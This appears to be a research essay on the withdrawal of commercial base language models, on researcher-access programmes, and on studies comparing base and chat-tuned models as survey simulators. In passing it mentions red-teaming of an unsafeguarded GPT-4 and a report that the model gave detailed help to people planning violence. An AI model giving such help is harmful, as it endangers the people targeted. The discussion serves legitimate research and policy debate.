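From January 2024 until September 2026, davinci-002 and babbage-002 were the only base models on OpenAI's public API. Both had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, which made them useless for simulating opinion about recent events. The early cutoff also gave them an unusual advantage for simulator research, because their training text predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and so contained no transcripts of people talking to it.

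OpenAI did not promote babbage-002 or davinci-002. On its page for davinci-002, it rated the model's intelligence "low" and told most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On August 29, 2024, OpenAI announced that it would block new fine-tuning on both models from October 28, and recommended gpt-4o-mini instead. Existing fine-tuned versions kept working. According to Microsoft's catalogue, davinci-002 was used mainly for fine-tuning, so the change removed the main commercial reason for new customers to choose it. Microsoft retired both models from its cloud on January 27, 2025, twenty months before OpenAI did.

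OpenAI gave final notice on September 26, 2025, and set the shutdown for September 28, 2026. That year of notice was longer than the six-month minimum in its current policy for generally available models, and much longer than the three days Codex users had received. The suggested substitutes, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, were both chat-tuned, so researchers had time to finish their work but no base model on OpenAI's API to move to.

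Fine-tuned versions of the two models remained available for twenty-five days after the originals, until October 23, 2026, a date OpenAI set in April 2026. Until then, a researcher who had fine-tuned davinci-002 on old letters or forum posts before October 2024 could still use the result, which would still have been a model trained only to continue documents. Researchers who had not fine-tuned one before October 2024 could no longer do so.

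OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests "through the standard API". It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity, meaning hardware reserved for one customer, through its sales team after the shutdown date. The company doesn't say whether this offer covers davinci-002, and a doctoral student probably couldn't afford reserved hardware.

### Did any other company sell a base model?

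At least two did, Cohere and AI21, and both stopped.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, offered models called xlarge and medium through its Generate endpoint. It later renamed them "base" and "base-light" to distinguish them from its instruction-following "command" models. The post about proxy access lists xlarge and davinci-002 as publicly available base models, so simulator researchers knew about xlarge. It is unclear exactly when Cohere withdrew it. Cohere's *Deprecations* has no entry for the base models, but it records that the company retired the whole Generate endpoint on September 15, 2025, so they can't have been available there after that. Cohere's *Migrating from the Generate API to the Chat API* explains that Generate worked with raw prompts, while its replacement uses a conversation between a user and an assistant.

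AI21, an Israeli company, sold J2-Jumbo and J2-Grande, two of its Jurassic-2 models, in both plain and "Instruct" versions. The smallest model, J2-Large, came only in a plain version. AI21 didn't label the plain versions "base models", but the separate instruct versions suggest that they were. The company then merged each pair and gave every model instruct capabilities. In an undated notice, *Jurassic-2 Model Renaming*, AI21 told customers they needn't do anything, because requests for the old names would go to the new models automatically. Anyone who had chosen J2-Jumbo because it lacked instruction tuning would start getting an instruction-tuned model under the same name.

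Anthropic seems never to have sold access to a base model. Its text completions endpoint served Claude, the assistant. Anthropic's *Legacy API* shows that the server required each prompt to open with a turn marked "Human".

It is less clear whether Google ever offered a public base model. Its PaLM 2 API, from 2023, had separate models for text and chat, and the text model took a prompt and returned a continuation. However, Google's *PaLM 2 models* describes the text model as optimized for language tasks such as code generation, which implies training beyond pretraining. Google's documentation doesn't list a plain pretrained version, and there is no good evidence that the company ever sold one.

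The commercial supply of base models was always small, consisting of OpenAI's models, Cohere's two and AI21's three. By late 2025, only OpenAI's davinci-002 and babbage-002 were still available. The three companies had different customers, but each withdrew most or all of its base models, which suggests that the causes were not specific to OpenAI.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in its July 2023 plan. It reported that the chat endpoint, introduced that March, accounted for 97 percent of GPT usage on its API. It wanted to use its computing capacity better and focus its work on one interface. It also argued that structured prompts often gave better results and lowered the risk of prompt injection.

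The 97 percent figure probably understates demand for the older kind of model. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, so developers had a strong reason to switch whichever format they preferred. OpenAI had also put its newest models only on the chat endpoint, so developers who wanted them had to use it. One developer in the Codex thread had already complained about this, and saw no difference between the two endpoints except that chat gave users less control. But the remaining 3 percent included the instruction-tuned completion models, which were popular, so the share that went to base models must have been smaller still, and they were a very small part of the business even if the figure is biased.

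Prompt injection explains the preference for chat, but not the withdrawal of particular base models. OpenAI replaced davinci with davinci-002 on the same endpoint, where developers still mixed instructions with other text, so the risk didn't change. Computing capacity is a better explanation. OpenAI retired a model that cost $20 per million tokens and steered its users to one that cost $2, which fits a company trying to free up hardware.

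By September 2025, OpenAI's reasons had become more general. It said it was retiring a set of older models "with declining usage", including gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and several old chat models, to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. The decline is plausible given the competition, but OpenAI had contributed to it by stopping new fine-tuning the year before and telling most customers to use other models. The point about choice is fair for ordinary developers, since a newcomer building a customer service bot could have picked davinci-002, a base model poorly suited to the task.

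### What it costs to keep an old model running

Neither notice included a figure for the saving. Anthropic was more specific about its Claude models, writing in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grows "roughly linearly" with the number of models. The same reasoning applies to base models, which run on the same kind of hardware.

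The total cost of serving models can be written as

cost = N × F + v × U

where N is the number of models, F is the cost of keeping one of them loaded and ready, U is the total number of tokens that customers request, and v is the additional cost of each token. If customers spread the same requests over more models, U stays the same and N goes up, so the total rises by F for each model added. That is the linear growth Anthropic describes. It depends on F being substantial, and for a large model it is. The weights have to sit in the memory of many processors before the model can answer anything, and loading them from storage can take minutes.

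Suppose a model with around a trillion parameters needs 32 high-end processors, which together cost the company $35 an hour, and customers would pay $500 an hour to keep them fully busy. The model covers its costs once it is busy 7 percent of the time. At 25 percent, it brings in $125 an hour, a profit of $90. On these assumptions, a company could keep offering a fairly unpopular old model and still make money.

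But the same processors could run a new model that is busy 70 percent of the time and brings in $350 an hour. By keeping the old model, the company gives up $225 an hour, or about $164,000 a month. When processors are scarce, as they have been for most of the period, an old model can therefore be profitable and still not be worth keeping. OpenAI's remark about optimizing its computing capacity fits this explanation.

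Research use makes the problem worse because it comes in bursts. An experiment with 80,000 requests of 4,000 tokens each uses 320 million tokens. At a limit of 400,000 tokens a minute, it would take more than thirteen hours, after which the researcher might send nothing for weeks. Researchers also tend to run experiments at the same time, just before conference deadlines. The company has to keep enough spare capacity for these peaks or let the service fail during them.

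The argument is weaker for davinci-002 than for a trillion-parameter model. A smaller model needs fewer processors, so F is lower, and it takes less time to load. But the income was also tiny: a study that drew 1,000 continuations of 500 tokens each would have paid OpenAI about one dollar. Researchers could have depended heavily on the model without visibly affecting its revenue. The remaining burden was probably the engineering work of keeping an old model running each time the rest of the system changed. Anthropic mentions complexity as well as cost, and complexity may be the larger burden for a small model.

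Companies still have alternatives to complete withdrawal. A company could limit each user to a few requests a minute, which is enough for someone reading and branching text by hand but prevents large bursts. It could also make the model available for a few days each month, or queue requests and answer them when processors are free. Many researchers would accept a wait of several hours. Anthropic says it is exploring ways to keep some retired models available as costs fall, and it lists restricted research on past models among the harms of retirement.

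Keeping the weights costs very little by comparison, because a stored file needs no processors. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model put to significant internal use after the promise, for at least as long as the company exists. It's unclear whether the promise covers the base models behind Claude. OpenAI doesn't say in its list of retirements what happens to the weights of davinci or code-davinci-002.

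### Misuse and copying

Two other explanations are common among users. OpenAI hasn't given either as a reason for withdrawing a base model, so both are inferences.

One reason for withdrawing base models is misuse. A base model isn't trained to refuse, so if a prompt looks like the beginning of a piece of propaganda, the model is likely to continue it with more propaganda. OpenAI (2020) worried about misuse from the start. It reviewed applications before they could go live, and considered open-ended uses, where people could generate large amounts of text from any prompt, "especially susceptible to misuse". Simulator researchers work in much the same open-ended way. In the *Who is still using Codex?* thread, the developer who complained about the chat endpoint suspected that OpenAI wanted to phase out text completion so that it could put more guardrails on its models.

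The timing is evidence against safety concerns as the cause of the shutdowns. OpenAI released two new unguarded models in 2023, when it was supposedly trying to get rid of such models, and kept them on sale for three years. Its policy allows shorter notice when there is a safety concern, but the company gave users of davinci-002 a year. By then, the model was also too weak to pose much danger compared with models anyone could download. OpenAI does say at the top of its list of retirements that it retires old models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but this applies to every model on the page, including the chat models.

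The other explanation is that companies wanted to prevent copying. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a practice known as distillation, and log probabilities make this easier. A copied base model would be a good starting point for a rival's own assistant. This concern is reasonable for a company's newest models, but it can't have mattered much for davinci-002 in 2025, when a competitor would have gained little from copying a small model with data from 2021.

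Both explanations are more convincing for the models that OpenAI never sold. A base model from the GPT-4 generation or later would have been far more useful to a propagandist or a competitor than davinci-002 was, so OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep it private even if serving it cost nothing. If that is right, cheaper hardware might lead OpenAI to sell access to an old base model again, but not to a current one.

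## Who can still get a closed base model through a research programme?

Almost nobody outside the companies that make closed base models can still get access to one this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for outside researchers, but these don't offer base models. In 2023 OpenAI let some outsiders use two base models that it had closed to the public or never opened. Most public knowledge of one of them, the GPT-4 base model, comes from a single user.

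### Two offers in March 2023

After OpenAI ended Codex, it made an exception for researchers through its Researcher Access Program, according to an announcement copied in jkronand's Twitter thread. Researchers who wanted to keep using code-davinci-002 had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided whom to approve.

*OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an AI Snake Oil blog post from the same week, reported that at least 96 papers since August 2021 had mentioned Codex in their abstracts. If someone reruns one of those experiments on a newer model and gets a different result, they can only tell whether the new model or a mistake in the original paper caused the difference by using the old model. AI Snake Oil objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or how many would get in. OpenAI had promised access only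 "for a limited period of time" and gave no end date.

OpenAI's earlier academic programme for its API was also selective. OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applicants when it was working with "a very limited number of researchers", and it prioritised work on fairness and representation.

Some people used code-davinci-002 through someone else. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* offered "proxied" access, which presumably meant that a person with an approved account submitted other people's prompts and returned the results. This gave access to writers and independent researchers whom OpenAI might have turned down, but either OpenAI or the account holder could withdraw it.

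Sam Altman made the second offer publicly that same month, telling researchers they could have access to GPT-4's base model. This was potentially much more useful to them, because GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and customers could get only the chat-tuned version.

Very few people seem to have received access to the GPT-4 base model. In late 2023, a LessWrong user called mishka asked people with access to share their experiences in a thread titled *Impressions from base GPT-4*. gwern, a writer who had experimented with GPT-3 since 2020, tried to work out who had access and could find only janus and perhaps two others, plus some people who used the model through them. This is an outsider's estimate and wouldn't include researchers under confidentiality agreements.

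A few outputs became public by another route. In August 2023, the humorist Simon Rich and two friends published *I Am Code*, a book of poems by code-davinci-002. Dan Selsam, a friend of theirs at OpenAI, had also sent Rich some jokes by a newer, unreleased model, including the mock headline "Girlfriend loves you for who you pretended to be". Rich later called this model "base4", and gwern concluded that it was GPT-4's base model. Rich apparently saw only what Selsam chose to send and never used the model himself.

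People sometimes also mistake the reports of GPT-4's early testers for descriptions of the base model. Before the release, OpenAI had about 50 outsiders try to provoke harmful behavior. One of them, Nathan Labenz, spent two months on it and described a model that would do anything a user asked. But he also wrote that this version, "GPT-4-early", had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning and that OpenAI had trained it to be "purely helpful". A helpful-only model is an assistant without refusals, so it is no closer to a simulator than an ordinary assistant is.

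### What janus reported about GPT-4's base model

janus answered mishka's question with a collection of impressions, taken mostly from old chat messages. These are qualitative reports by one user, who had used the model in a deep, open-ended way only twice. janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any outputs, and where the post would have quoted a favorite passage, it has the word "redacted".

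janus found the model much more intelligent than code-davinci-002, and thought the improvement was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002. Working in Loom with four continuations of 100 tokens each, janus often found that all four contained correct and insightful points. With the earlier models, much of the text on technical subjects had been nonsense.

The model was also good at inferring who had written a prompt, an ability janus calls "truesight". Once janus had carefully written more than a couple of paragraphs, the model's continuations usually reflected janus's actual views and situation. It still made some regular mistakes, such as placing the text on LessWrong in 2020 or 2021. When janus wrote less, the continuations portrayed a stereotype with more formal education, more conventional interests and more fanatical opinions than janus had. These errors mostly disappeared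 when janus wrote more.

This is roughly what the persona formula predicts. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against a particular author, and each paragraph is ten times as likely to come from that author as from anyone else. After four paragraphs, the odds are even. With a weaker model, for which each paragraph is only three times as likely, it would take eight or nine. These numbers are invented, but they show how a stronger predictor could identify an author from a short text from which GPT-3 could have inferred very little.

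If janus is right, a stronger base model would imitate a particular survey respondent better from a long life story. Given only age, sex and party, it might still produce a stereotype, and a more convincing one than a weaker model would.

janus also found the model much less tolerant of incoherent prompts. When a text contradicted itself, the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 base models tended to carry on, sometimes by turning the contradiction into part of a surreal story. GPT-4's base model often failed to continue normally unless something in the story explained the flaw. Several times it produced a complaint about the gibberish it had just generated and then ended the document.

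This made the model harder to steer. janus could steer earlier base models to almost any outcome by choosing among branches, but that sometimes wasn't enough with this one, because it kept to one interpretation of the prompt. janus compared this to working with chat-tuned models, except that the resistance depended on the prompt rather than on one fixed personality. janus also thought the model's interpretation was often correct. If the prompt included text written by a chat-tuned model, the continuations often became just as repetitive.

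gwern suggested that the model had stronger expectations because it had learned from more text, and perhaps from better text with fewer contradictions. It would then draw firm conclusions from small details, including details that the author had put there by accident. That would account for both the truesight and the intolerance of errors.

These results should be read with caution because janus chose which branches to continue and the prompts included janus's own writing, so they partly reflect one person's taste and skill. But some of the claims would be easy to test. A researcher with a completions endpoint and log probabilities could take 100 coherent prompts, insert one contradiction into each, and compare the probability that the model ends the document early with and without the contradiction. This would take an afternoon, but nobody outside OpenAI can do it without special permission,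 so janus's impressions are still the main public account of how GPT-4's base model behaves as a simulator.

### What the current programmes offer

OpenAI still has a Researcher Access Program, but it now helps researchers pay for any publicly available model. The *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 of API credits, which researchers can spend within 12 months.

Until September 28, 2026, those models included davinci-002. With short prompts, a full grant would have paid for about a million 500-token continuations, enough for a large study. Since the shutdown, researchers can't use the credits on any base model.

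The review schedule also made it hard to use a grant for a last round of experiments. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews applications in March, June, September and December and issues credits about four to six weeks after each review ends. Someone who applied in July 2026 to finish a study on davinci-002 would have waited for the September review and received the credits after the model had been withdrawn.

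Applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research. This excludes independent researchers, who did much of the early work on simulators. Researchers in the programme must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. A realistic simulation of an electorate includes some people with hateful opinions, and if OpenAI suspends a researcher's account for generating their views, the researcher has to appeal like any other customer.

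OpenAI opened a much larger programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, in 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists*, it would begin with 10,000 people and grow to 100,000. In a forum announcement, *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers*, OpenAI promises access to its frontier models, including the GPT-5.6 family, for tasks such as preparing grant applications and testing hypotheses. The programme helps scientists who want to use an assistant in their work, but it offers nothing new to those who want to study how a language model behaves without an assistant's training.

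Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, but Anthropic says it can't extend access to "any nonpublic or experimental models" through it. That rules out all of Anthropic's base models, since it has never sold one. Its AI for Science programme has the same restriction. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentions thousands of applications a month, which would make individual arrangements hard to manage. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships".

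| Programme | What researchers get | Models | When the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of credits for 12 months | Publicly available only | Every three months |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Free use of ChatGPT's advanced features | Current assistants | No schedule in the announcement |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Free credits for safety and alignment research | No nonpublic or experimental models | First Monday of each month |
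| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $20,000 of credits for six months | No nonpublic models | First Monday of each month |

Private arrangements are still possible. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes access for selected researchers since 2022, before Claude was on sale, though to Claude itself rather than a base model. Later, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, became a contractor at Anthropic to get the same model access as an employee for a project on scheming in Claude 3 Opus. The contract prohibited the researcher from disclosing confidential information without Anthropic's written permission. It is unclear whether employee-level access included base models, but an arrangement like this looks like the most realistic way for an outsider to repeat something like the coin-flip comparison on a Claude base model. It depends on knowing people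 at Anthropic and having a project the company wants.

### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

A company can keep a model available to researchers after retiring it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3. Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat website and, by request, on the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), the company says it means to approve requests "liberally" and encourages anyone who would find the model valuable to apply. It chose Opus 3 partly for its character, which many users and researchers had grown attached to, and it hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

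Opus 3 is a chat-tuned model. Researchers can still study the character that Anthropic trained into it, and they can probably still write the beginning of its reply, because the model predates the removal of prefill. But they can't use it to see what the model would have written before it was trained to be Claude.

Anthropic's promise to preserve weights may not help either, since it doesn't clearly cover base models. Nobody can reliably recover a base model from the final version, so Opus 3's base model survives only if Anthropic saved a copy from before post-training. It may well have, since companies often reuse such copies.

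### What outside researchers need

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied how limited access affects research on AI safety. They examined which kinds of access published papers had relied on, and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They sorted access into five categories:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts automatically, reading the output and its probabilities, and choosing how the model draws tokens.
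- **Fine-tuning:** training the model further, on examples or with a reward.
- **Inspecting:** looking at the model's parameters and at the computations inside it.
- **Modifying:** changing those parameters or computations.
- **Meta:** getting the training data, copies saved during training, technical information, and "model families", which are sets of related models that differ in a systematic way.

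A base model and the assistant made from it form a small model family, since they differ only in post-training. In 2022, users could compare the members of one such family, code-davinci-002 and the text-davinci models. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies provide families like this, and specifically mentioned models that differ in whether and how the developer fine-tuned them.

They found that access often determined what researchers studied. Some gave up whole projects because they couldn't get a suitable model, particularly when the behavior they wanted to understand appeared only in the most capable ones. Others could run their experiments but not explain the results, because the company hadn't disclosed how it had built or trained the model. Work on the internal mechanisms of models needed the most access. The researchers agreed that mature methods for studying these mechanisms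 would be very useful for checking a model's safety, but disagreed about whether anyone could develop them.

Bucknall and Trager also found that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, because evaluators mostly tested behavior. Most simulator research also studies behavior, so it needs sampling and probabilities, which OpenAI's completions endpoint supplied for years, and rarely needs access to the model's internals. On their scale, simulator researchers are asking for fairly modest access, but to a model that companies no longer offer.

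The study has limits as evidence about simulation. It covered alignment, evaluations, interpretability and robustness, so it provides little evidence about social scientists who use models in place of survey respondents. It is also three years old. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" with output probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning and model families, at least for trusted researchers on relevant projects. The companies have since moved further from these recommendations. The newest closed models return fewer probabilities than the old ones did. OpenAI stopped accepting new organizations for self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

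Information about training data is also still scarce. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, published new results in December 2025. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic got credit on only three of the first seventeen indicators, which all concern data. It described in general terms how it gets data, named its web crawler, and explained how it notifies users whose data it trains on. It didn't disclose how much data it used or in which languages, citing competition and intellectual property.

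These gaps would matter even if Anthropic gave outsiders a base model. A researcher who wanted to simulate Brazilian voters would need to know how much Brazilian writing the model was trained on. Anthropic does say that the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included conversations from users who had agreed to it, and text the company had generated itself. If some of that went into pretraining, the base model would already have been trained on a lot of text from Claude, and a researcher who found assistant-like characters in its output couldn't easily tell where they came from.

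### Does European regulation help?

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires some outside access to unreleased versions of models. Signatories agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, where appropriate, to versions with "the fewest safety mitigations". The code's example is a helpful-only model.

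That phrase, read literally, could cover a base model, which has had no safety training. But the code's purpose is to measure how dangerous a model could be, and a helpful-only model suits that purpose better. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs one that tries to answer. A company could therefore reasonably argue that a helpful-only model is enough.

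Current practice seems to follow that reading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which apparently meant a version without the usual restrictions. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR and the British and American government institutes for AI testing among its outside evaluators. Neither statement shows that evaluators have received a base model. Even if they have, the code does not provide access for a sociologist who wants to simulate a town meeting.

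### Should companies restrict access this tightly?

Bucknall and Trager accept that companies have good reasons not to fully release their most capable models. Controlled access makes misuse easier to prevent and gives governments time to prepare. Reports about early versions of GPT-4 support this. A magazine article quoted in *Impressions from base GPT-4* describes how, before safety training, the model gave detailed and creative help to people planning violence. A skilled user could often get similar text from a base model.

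Copying the model is another concern, but usage limits would reduce the risk. A cap of a million tokens a day allows 365 million a year, probably far too few to reproduce a large model's pretraining.

The remaining argument for restriction is the cost of keeping a little-used model running. That cost applies to every old model, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic could make an exception for Opus 3 but OpenAI couldn't for davinci-002.

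Access by special permission produces weak evidence. When a company picks a few users without explaining how it chose them, nobody can tell whether their experience is typical, and other researchers can't repeat their experiments. Those users also have a reason not to criticize the company, since they may want access to its next model.

Restrictions on publication make this worse. janus couldn't show readers the text behind the impressions of GPT-4's base model. OpenAI can also discourage publication without a formal rule. *I Am Code* says that Selsam at first loved the poems a group of humorists had generated with code-davinci-002, and had one framed in his office. After they began to describe the model as an author, he told them that many people in the industry wanted the public to see AI as "merely a tool", and he stopped working with them because of the risk to his reputation. Simulator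 researchers often describe a model's output as the work of a character, so they could easily face the same objection.

Delay is a smaller problem, but it matters when a model has a shutdown date. Quarterly reviews are too slow for a researcher who learns shortly before the shutdown that an experiment needs one more control.

A company could reasonably limit access to its current base models to a few vetted groups. It has much less reason to be that strict with a model like davinci-002, which anyone could pay to use until September 2026. OpenAI already vets institutions for riskier uses. Its *Life science research special access program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in areas of biology that could also help someone make a weapon. OpenAI could use a simpler version of that process for its retired base models, with published criteria and a fixed end date.

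## How well can a chat-tuned model stand in for a base model?

Outsiders can rarely get access to a closed base model, so most researchers who simulate people use chat-tuned models instead. How well this works depends on what they want to learn. A pollster may only want the percentage of Americans who would choose each answer to a survey question. Asking a strong chat-tuned model for those percentages gives more accurate results than collecting answers from a base model. A researcher who wants individual answers as varied as real people's usually gets better ones from a base model.

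Four studies published between October 2025 and September 2026 support this. They compare base and chat-tuned versions only for open-weight models, because outsiders can't get both versions of any other model.

### Two ways to score a simulated population

Three of the studies compare the shares of real people who chose each answer with the shares in the model's output. They use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

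TVD = ½ × sum over answers of |people's share − model's share|

The distance is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the two sets of shares to match. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Normalized entropy describes how evenly one set of answers is spread. If there are K possible answers and p is the share of each,

H = −(sum over answers of p × ln p) / ln K

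This is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a survey asks whether the gas tax should go up.

| Answer | People | Chat-tuned model | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Somewhat oppose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Somewhat support | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Strongly support | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

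The differences add up to 0.90, so the distance is 0.45. Normalized entropy falls from about 0.92 for the people to about 0.39 for the model. The model still ranks the four answers in the right order of popularity, so it would have passed a test that checked only the most common answer.

A model can also have the right entropy but the wrong answers. If it reversed the people's shares, so that 40 percent strongly supported the tax, its entropy would match theirs exactly but its distance would be 0.40. A model that gave each answer a share of 0.25 would have a distance of only 0.20, less than half that of the chat-tuned model in the table. Researchers use equal shares as a baseline because producing them requires no knowledge of the population.

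### Producing answers and estimating percentages

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed about simulated opinion because they mixed up two tasks. In emulation, the model answers many times as individual people, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages for the whole population in one reply.

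They tested both tasks on three base models and the chat-tuned version of each. They used 59 questions about economic life, each with four possible answers, from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel survey. They ran every question once for Americans in general and once for each of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript. A transcript simulating a Democrat began with a question about politics and the reply "I am a Democrat." The interviewer then asked the survey question, and the model wrote the participant's answer in its own words. The chat-tuned models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. Each model answered every question 100 times, and another language model matched the replies to Pew's four options.

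The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. Equal shares would score 0.271.

| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, chat-tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model was the better emulator in all 21 comparisons (three base and chat-tuned pairs, each tested on the general population and six groups). Chat-tuned models were generally better at estimation, but by a much smaller margin, and the 7B pair was roughly tied. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues could test only as an estimator, had the lowest error overall, at 0.142.

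The base models were not very accurate emulators, though. They beat equal shares in only 11 of the 21 cases. On a second measure, which counts an error as larger the further it is from the right answer on the scale, they beat equal shares in 20 of the 21 cases, so many of their misplaced answers were close to the right ones.

Some of this error is due to chance. If 80 people answered the gas tax question according to the true shares in the example above, the shares in their answers would typically be about 0.07 away from the true ones. The base models' distances are around 0.26, so most of their error is not due to chance.

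The base models also reproduced the differences between groups more accurately. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the Pew data and in the simulations. The base models' distances had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the chat-tuned models. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size. Chat-tuned models roughly doubled them, which would mislead anyone using simulated Democrats and Republicans to study polarization.

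The instructions may have made the chat-tuned models look somewhat worse than they are. The wording "the response that a person with the following attribute would give" could be read as a request for the typical response. But the chat-tuned models still did worse on Americans in general, where the instruction was to give the full range of opinion. Their replies to the same question also shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' replies did, even though the chat-tuned models ran at a temperature of 1.5, which should have made their answers more varied.

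### Why more calls don't help

The usual way to simulate a survey with a chat-tuned model is to describe a different person in each call and combine the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tried this with GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions that had five-point scales. They used 100 descriptions, each giving a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. When they left out the descriptions and asked the model once per question what percentage of people would choose each answer, the distance fell to 0.22.

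Jang and colleagues also drew descriptions from the respondents who had actually answered each question. The distance was 0.48, no better than before, so the choice of people was not the problem.

They then took 100 combinations of a described person and a question and repeated each one 50 times. In 57 of them, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave the same answer in more than 90 percent of calls. Since many different people fit each description, a faithful simulation would vary between calls. When answers vary this little, 10,000 calls on the same 100 descriptions give almost the same result as the first 100.

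The same thing happened when the prompt included the right distribution. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. It evidently used the instruction only to pick the more likely answer.

A higher temperature can't realistically fix this. Temperature divides the model's raw scores, called logits, before the program turns them into probabilities. If two answers have a gap of g between their logits, a 70/30 split requires

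exp(g / T) = 0.70 / 0.30, so T = g / 0.847

For this prompt the gap was 14.75, which gives a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's API allowed a maximum of 2. Even without that limit, a temperature of 17 would also raise the probabilities of thousands of irrelevant tokens, so the output would be gibberish.

To find the source of the problem, Jang and colleagues compared base and chat-tuned versions of three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked for samples from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin. The average distance between the samples and the stated distribution rose from 0.19 in the base version to 0.34 in the chat-tuned version for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. All three base models failed on the two most complicated distributions. The base models also had three worked examples in the prompt, because they don't reliably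 follow bare instructions, while the chat-tuned models had none.

The three examples can't explain the results of the next experiment, in which only the weights changed and the prompt stayed the same. Jang and colleagues took the difference between Qwen's chat-tuned and base weights and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The distance was 0.198 for the base model alone, 0.459 with the full difference added, and 0.519 with 125 percent of it. A version of Qwen with extensive further pretraining on other data, but no instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.168, so additional training alone doesn't cause the problem.

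In another model, OLMo 2, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues did not run base models on the Pew questions, so these results mainly help explain the emulation gap that Grief-Albert and colleagues found.

### When people agree, and when they don't

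If base models are better emulators, it is surprising that chat-tuned models lead the largest ranking of simulators. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including opinion surveys from Africa and Latin America, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests. They scored each model by how much it improved on equal shares:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of equal shares)

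A perfect model scores 100, and one that is no better than equal shares scores 0. The chat-tuned model in the gas tax example would score −125. (SimBench uses the average for the whole dataset in the denominator, because a single question on which people split evenly would make it zero.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.8, followed by the same model with reasoning turned on. GPT-4.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, was seventeenth with 15.9, and ten models scored below zero.

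Among large models, the chat-tuned version usually scored higher than its base. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after. For some small models, the base version scored higher. Qwen2.5 3B scored 8.8 before post-training and −12.0 after.

Base models tend to match human answers more closely on questions where people disagree, while chat-tuned models tend to match them less closely, a difference the overall scores don't show. Hu and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted total variation distance from the normalized entropy of the human answers, adjusting for each model and dataset. The coefficient was −0.245 for base models and +0.100 for chat-tuned models. If entropy rose from 0.5 on one question to 0.9 on another, the distance would be expected to fall by about 0.10 for a base model and rise by about 0.04 for a chat-tuned model.

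They also compared 13 base models with their chat-tuned versions. On questions where people nearly all agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more varied and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, the base models did better. The gas tax question has an entropy of 0.92, so a base model would be the better choice for it.

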